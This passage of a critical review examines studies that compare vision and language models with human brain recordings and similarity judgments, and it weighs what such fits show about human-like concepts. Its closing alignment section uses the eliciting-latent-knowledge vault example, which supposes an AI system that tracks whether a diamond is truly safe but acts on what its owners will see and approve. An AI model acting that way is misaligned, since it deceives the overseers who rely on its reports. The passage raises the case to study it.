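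The method also found that activity in a group of voxels with no known preference followed features for people, relationships and pronouns, a pattern that researchers hadn't specified in advance. In five of the eight participants, most voxels with this profile lay in a region that other studies have linked to thinking about other people's minds. The search used no information about anatomy, so the location independently supports the labels. Three participants didn't clearly show the pattern.

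Other feature names are weaker evidence of shared concepts. Two of the most widely used features, for example, tracked the number of tokens in a sentence. Rare words often split into several tokens, so these features may represent word frequency or difficulty.

The autoencoder orders its features from general to specific, and most of the prediction came from the first 128 features, 0.4% of the total. Lepori and colleagues interpret this as a deeper match between models and brains than a score alone can show, though they acknowledge that a voxel combines signals from so many neurons that it may not capture finer distinctions.

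Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, asked how many dimensions a fit needs. They fitted a ridge regression with weights $W$ and found the $k$ strongest patterns, $V_k$, in the brain responses it predicted. The columns of

$$A_k = W V_k$$

give the directions in the language model's activations that produce those patterns. They kept only these directions, fitted a new regression, and increased $k$ until the score stopped improving. In two datasets recorded with electrodes inside the skull and one with fMRI, 1–3% of the dimensions were enough to match the full score. Directions learned from some participants also worked for others.

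Very different language models may score alike because they share a few dimensions, as Chen and Bonner's results suggest for vision. The number of dimensions may be low because of the brain itself, coarse recordings or gaps in the model, and Paris and Finn can't tell which.

The directions that predicted brain activity differed from those along which the activations varied most. It took hundreds of the highest-variance directions to reach the same score. This is compatible with Lepori and colleagues' finding that general features account for the fit, because a feature can be general, meaning useful for describing many sentences, without lying along a high-variance direction. The regression also used only some of the general features.

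Paris and Finn then tested which properties of the text and speech they could decode from the brain-predictive directions. They could decode the loudness of the speech even though the language models had received only a transcript, so the directions must have contained properties of the words that correlate with loudness. The type of recording also affected which properties stood out. The property profiles from the two electrode datasets correlated at 0.70 with each other, but at −0.11 and −0.12 with the fMRI profile. A list of "brain-like" features from one kind of recording may therefore partly reflect the recording method.

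Naming a feature narrows what a good fit might mean, but the name is a hypothesis. It usually comes from the texts that activate the feature most, and weaker activations may follow a different pattern. When several features vary together, the lasso may keep one and drop the others, so the chosen feature may not be the one the voxel responds to. Lepori and colleagues argue that they don't need the features to affect the language model's behavior, since they use them only to describe brain responses. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a claim that the model and the brain use the same concept does need evidence that the features affect the model's behavior.

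Lepori and colleagues suggest designing stimuli to drive particular groups of voxels, and researchers could use this approach to test a feature's label. If the label is "scenery", they could look for sentences that strongly activate the feature without describing a place, and for descriptions of places that barely activate it. If the voxels' responses followed the feature in both cases, the voxels and the model would share something other than the concept of scenery.

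## Claims that AI systems have human-like concepts

### A vision model in training

Raugel and colleagues conclude their study of DINOv3 by writing that their findings show "how machines can come to see like us". Their experiment is well suited to finding what raises a brain score because they trained the networks themselves and could change one thing at a time.

Four versions of DINOv3, with 21 million to 1.1 billion weights, learned from the same 1.7 billion photographs. Three copies of a 300-million-weight version learned from 10 million images each, one from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. The team also tested a version with 7 billion weights at many points during its training.

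Training improved the fit more than size did. It raised the 7-billion-weight network's average correlation across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the score reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. Among the four smaller networks, a fiftyfold increase in weights raised the average from 0.096 to 0.107. All four scored above the largest network's 0.09, so the two sets of averages may not be comparable. These are raw correlations, so we can't tell how much of the repeatable response each network failed to predict.

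The copy trained on everyday photographs scored higher than the other two, even in V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because human brains also learn from such scenes. But the people in the scanner also viewed everyday photographs, so a network trained on satellite images had to process unfamiliar material, and its features may have distinguished the test pictures less well. Showing people satellite images would help separate the two explanations.

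The study also compares the order of processing in the model and the brain. Early layers best predicted regions near V1 and later layers best predicted regions further away, though the relation was loose (r = 0.38). In MEG recordings of four people, the order of the layers matched the order of the brain's responses more closely. The paper gives this correlation as 0.96 in the main text and 0.84 in a figure caption.

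As the network trained, scores for brain regions far from V1 took longer to reach half their final value. These regions also tend to grow most between infancy and adulthood, and to have thicker cortex and less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The paper suggests a possible parallel with children's brain development. However, these properties tend to change together from sensory to frontal cortex, so the separate correlations may be largely one finding. Any network that learns simple features before complex ones might also show this pattern.

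The fit supports only one of the five claims about concepts, linear readability. Raugel and colleagues define a representation as "linearly readable information", and their conclusion is reasonable under that definition. They also say that the semantic structure of the brain's representations is still an open question, so their results can't show that DINOv3 has the same concepts as people.

### Objects sorted by ChatGPT and Gemini

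*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on the THINGS odd-one-out task. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the three objects in each triplet, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Each model judged about 4.7 million triplets, the same number as in the human dataset.

The team then described each of the 1,854 objects with 66 non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero, and adjusted these numbers until the inner products between objects predicted the model's choices. They kept 66 dimensions because earlier work had found 66 in the human choices. Most of the dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

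Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. This is a lenient standard, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Some human dimensions, including "red", "black" and "tubular", had no counterpart in either model. The models made finer distinctions elsewhere, such as between livestock and wild animals.

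This part of the study fits no weights to human data and uses the models' own choices, so it gives some direct evidence that models and people use concepts in similar ways, at least when judging which objects are alike. It doesn't test what else the models do with a category, such as inferring that an unfamiliar animal can die.

The brain comparison provides much less evidence about ChatGPT and Gemini. Du and colleagues used recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose photographs neither model had judged, so they trained a ridge regression to predict each photograph's 66 values from the features of a third model, CLIP. They then fitted another ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from those predicted values. The comparison used no activations from ChatGPT or Gemini. The two models' choices only determined which 66 mixtures of CLIP's features the second regression could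 use.

The team put the 66 human dimensions through the same procedure and used their score as a standard.

| Source of the 66 dimensions | Share of the human dimensions' score, RSA | Share of the human dimensions' score, voxel regression |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | about 60% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | about 85% | nearly 100% |

RSA, which fits no further weights, shows a clear gap between the models and people. Fitting weights for each voxel removes most of that gap. But Gemini's dimensions matched most brain regions better than 66 dimensions derived from CLIP's own similarities, so Gemini's choices contributed to the match.

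Even a good match may reflect something other than the objects. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, used the 66 human dimensions to predict fMRI responses. Dimensions such as "outdoors" predicted responses in areas that respond to scenes. Contier and colleagues link this result to the natural backgrounds in the photographs.

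Du and colleagues call their results "compelling evidence" of fundamental similarities, but say the models' representations are not identical to human ones. The press left out that qualification. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025) says scientists "confirmed" that such models can develop human-like object concepts. This news agency story, which China Daily (2025) also ran, describes the 66 dimensions as strongly correlated with brain activity and doesn't mention CLIP. In the same story, He Huiguang, the study's corresponding author, says human concepts include an object's function, emotional value and cultural significance. Similarity judgments can reflect these only indirectly.

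Other papers make the claim for models trained on text alone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) says its findings "establish" that such representations can emerge without any experience of the world, based on how well language models' representations predict human judgments and match brain activity. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a more limited conclusion in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and concluded that the models lacked the features tied to the senses and to movement. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT had no dimensions for color or shape.

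### Words in GPT-2 and the brain

Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, argue that GPT-2 and the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area of the brain, arrange words in "common geometric patterns". They recorded from 81 electrodes in this area in three epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They kept one occurrence of each of 1,100 different words and reduced GPT-2's 1,600 activations for each word to 50 numbers.

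They fitted a linear regression on 990 words, used it to predict the electrodes' responses to the other 110, and repeated this until every word had been in the test set. They call this "zero-shot" because the test words weren't used to fit the regression. The regression's weights are still fitted to brain data, so the comparison isn't zero-shot in the sense of using a model's activations unchanged.

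The test is careful. The held-out words came from a continuous stretch of the podcast, which limits leakage from neighbouring words. The team also checked whether the regression was merely treating each test word like a similar training word, such as "monkey" like "baboon". When they replaced each test word's activations with those of its nearest training word, the predictions became significantly worse. Static word embeddings didn't pass this check. As expected, GPT-2's predictions failed in a nearby brain area that controls movement.

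Goldstein and colleagues argue that predicting new words is possible only if the two geometries match, because a linear regression "only reweights features". But reweighting features can change which words are closest together. Suppose GPT-2 and the brain both represent animacy and size, but on different scales:

| Word | Model (animacy, size) | Brain (animacy, size) |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1, 10 | 10, 1 |
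| Mouse | 1, −10 | 10, −1 |
| Lorry | −1, 10 | −10, 1 |
| Cup (held out) | −1, −10 | −10, −1 |

An elephant is ten times as close to a lorry as to a mouse in the model, but ten times as close to the mouse as to the lorry in the brain. A regression fitted on these three words still predicts the brain's response to "cup" perfectly, by multiplying animacy by 10 and dividing size by 10.

A linear map does preserve parallel differences. If the step from "mouse" to "elephant" is the same as the step from "cup" to "lorry" in the model, the two steps will also be the same in the predictions. One could call that a common geometric pattern, but it is much weaker than agreement about which words are alike.

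The study also tested the reverse direction. A deep network predicted GPT-2's activations from the electrode recordings, and each prediction was matched to the closest of the 110 test words. The AUC for the three patients combined was 0.70, meaning that the right word beat a randomly chosen wrong one roughly 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A linear version also worked, though less well. The study therefore supports linear readability and modest two-way prediction in three people.

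### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ask which dimensions different networks have in common. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, and built a table $S_m$ of the similarities between the photographs in each model $m$. They then looked for 50 dimensions, with no negative values, that reproduce the table as closely as possible:

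$$S_m \approx W_m W_m^\top.$$

Each column $w_{m,k}$ of $W_m$ is one dimension, with one number per photograph. To find out how widely a dimension is shared, they paired the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model and averaged the squared cosine similarity:

$$u(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} \cos^2\!\big(w_{m,k},\, w_{m',\pi(k)}\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $\pi(k)$ is the partner of dimension $k$ in model $m'$. If a dimension's partners in three other models have cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, its score is 0.45. A final correction removes the similarity that would arise by chance.

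The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model typically agree at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension was far from recurring perfectly. People who looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension found 78% of the least shared dimensions impossible to interpret, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Most of the widely shared dimensions grouped photographs by kind of object. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, an earlier study of only a few networks, had found mainly visual dimensions.

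Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half. The more shared half predicted recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques significantly better than the less shared half did. Across the 162 models, a model's average sharedness correlated with its IT prediction score at 0.74. These predictions used ridge regression, so they show only that the shared dimensions carry more of the information that drives IT responses.

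The comparison with people used no fitted weights. Predictions from the more shared half of the dimensions matched people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The more shared dimensions clearly did better, but people agree with each other on only about two thirds of triplets, so 42% is about a quarter of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

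How widely a dimension was shared across models was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to its own model's table of similarities. Dimensions found in only one network thus account for as much of its geometry as shared ones do. Someone who studied only the shared dimensions would understand the part of a network that makes most sense to people but miss much of the rest.

### Whether capable models converge

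In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their reasoning is that all these models learn from data produced by the same world, and that a model has few good ways to represent that world if it must do many tasks well.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours, which doesn't require a fitted linear map. They find an item's nearest neighbours in each of two models and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. If three of ten neighbours are the same, the score is 0.3. Larger and better language models had higher scores when compared with vision models, but the best scores were only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this reflects weak agreement or strong agreement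 obscured by noise. They also cite evidence that networks are similar to brains, much of which does come from fitted regressions.

Mahner and colleagues summarise several recent challenges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity measures, and that without this inflation models mainly share local neighbourhoods. Width can have this effect because, when two models have far more random units than stimuli, all pairs of stimuli are about equally dissimilar in both, so the models' similarity tables match even though neither contains anything meaningful. Two models that share only neighbourhoods might both put cats near dogs and buses near lorries, but differ in whether they place animals closer to plants or to vehicles. Other work found that image and text models align only when the images and text share enough information, and that similar behaviour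 can come from very different representations.

The 162 models give the hypothesis mixed support. Their shared dimensions appeared across architectures and training methods, as the hypothesis would predict. It also predicts that more capable models have more in common, but a model's average sharedness was unrelated to its accuracy on ImageNet (ρ = −0.04) or its number of weights (r = 0.08). *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) similarly found that scaling up ImageNet models made them more accurate without consistently bringing them closer to human similarity judgments.

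Convergence between models also doesn't imply convergence on human concepts, and fitted maps matter more to claims about human concepts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which argues that different kinds of model share one semantic structure, cites Du and colleagues' brain results in support. Since those results depend on CLIP's features and fitted weights, they aren't independent evidence that ChatGPT and the brain converged. Direct comparisons with human judgments tend to give less impressive results. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark of multimodal embedding models, the models agreed with people on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images, and some agreed on less than half of comparisons between texts.

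### Finding human intentions inside a model

Alignment researchers want AI systems to act on what people mean. One obstacle is ontology identification, the problem of finding the things people care about in an AI system's representation of the world. If a model has a single direction in its activations for "the patient is in pain", developers can monitor that direction or train the model to respond to it. They may not know what to look for if the model represents hospitals using concepts that don't correspond to human ones.

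A one-way fit can help find a candidate for the concept. Its weights identify a direction in the activations that varies with some human response, including responses that people would struggle to put into words. All the confounds described earlier apply to this candidate. A reverse fit can indicate how much of the model the human data leave unexplained, and concepts that people lack might be in that unexplained part.

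Brain data are also limited for this purpose because they reflect what people believe. In a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners watch through a camera. The system might have one feature for whether the diamond is there and another for whether it appears to be there. Suppose the owners watch 1,000 clips, and in ten of them a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners are fooled, so their brains respond to all ten as if the diamond were safe.

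A regression would then predict their brain activity slightly better from the feature for appearance than from the feature for the truth. A researcher who took the better-fitting feature to represent "the diamond is safe" would be wrong, and more recordings of the same kind would make this mistake more likely.

Finding the right feature also does not show that the model acts on it. The system might accurately represent whether the diamond is there but choose its actions based on whether the owners will approve of what they see. Both features lead to the same behavior in ordinary cases, so to tell which one the system uses, researchers would have to intervene on each or find situations in which the features conflict.

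Du and colleagues report a small example of a gap between a model's activations and its behavior. They compared human similarity judgments for 48 objects with two measures of the open model Qwen2-VL. Similarities based on the model's choices correlated with the human ones at 0.70, but those based on its activations correlated at only 0.42. The two measures of the model correlated with each other at just 0.38, so these activations alone would give a poor idea of how the model sorts objects. The activations came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language part produces an answer, so later layers might match the choices better.

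According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, the world itself breaks down into compact summaries that most capable minds will discover. "Tree" would be such a summary if almost any system that had to predict a forest ended up using it. The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that current models resemble people, and if it is true, ontology identification should be easier, even for systems built quite differently from today's.

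A one-way fit is weak evidence that an AI system has human-like concepts. A network with thousands of units may contain the information in a human summary without using that summary itself. For example, animacy may exist in the network only as an average over a thousand mixed units. Two-way fits and matching geometry are better evidence, but they could also arise because people shaped the training by taking the photographs, writing the captions and choosing the tasks.

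Some of Mahner and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this influence is substantial. Among networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from images had the least widely shared. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of similar networks trained on varied objects. The test photographs, too, show things that have a common English name. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased toward tasks people find useful.

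A stronger test would use systems with less human influence. Raugel and colleagues come closest, with networks trained on satellite and cell images. Training made both better at predicting human brain activity, which the researchers attribute to simple visual statistics that very different images share. This is modest evidence for natural abstractions at the level of edges and textures. It provides little evidence about concepts such as "animal", and none about "harm" or "consent".

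### How to word a result

Researchers can describe their findings without using the word "concept" for something they didn't test. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

| Result | What the study may report | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One-way fit | "The model's activations predicted this region's responses to new photographs of objects with a correlation of 0.40, against a noise ceiling of 0.50. A baseline of simple image features reached 0.25." | "Much of what drives this region's responses to such photographs is linearly readable from the model." |
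| Two-way fit | "The model explained 64% of the explainable variance in the region. The recordings explained 30% of the variance in the model's layer, and 70% in recordings of another person." | "The model contains much of the region's information, along with a good deal that these recordings do not account for." |
| Zero-shot match | "With no weights fitted to human data, the model chose the same odd one out as people in 55% of triplets. Guessing gives 33%, and the ceiling is 67%." | "The model's similarities between these objects partly agree with people's." |
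| Match on tie-breaking stimuli | "When shape and texture conflicted, people sorted by shape in 90% of cases and the model in 85%. A rival model with an equal brain score did so in 10%." | "The model follows shape over texture in these pictures, as people do, and the rival does not." |

Claims based on fits in both directions need a comparison with another person, because 30% would be a good result if people's recordings explained only 35% of one another. Claims based on tie-breaking stimuli should remain the most specific, because a model that classifies images by shape when texture conflicts with it may still differ from people in whether it classifies a toy dog as an animal.

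None of these results would justify saying that a model uses a concept. That claim would require showing, for example, that shifting the model's activations along the animacy direction changes its answers about whether an unfamiliar object could die but not its answers about the object's size.
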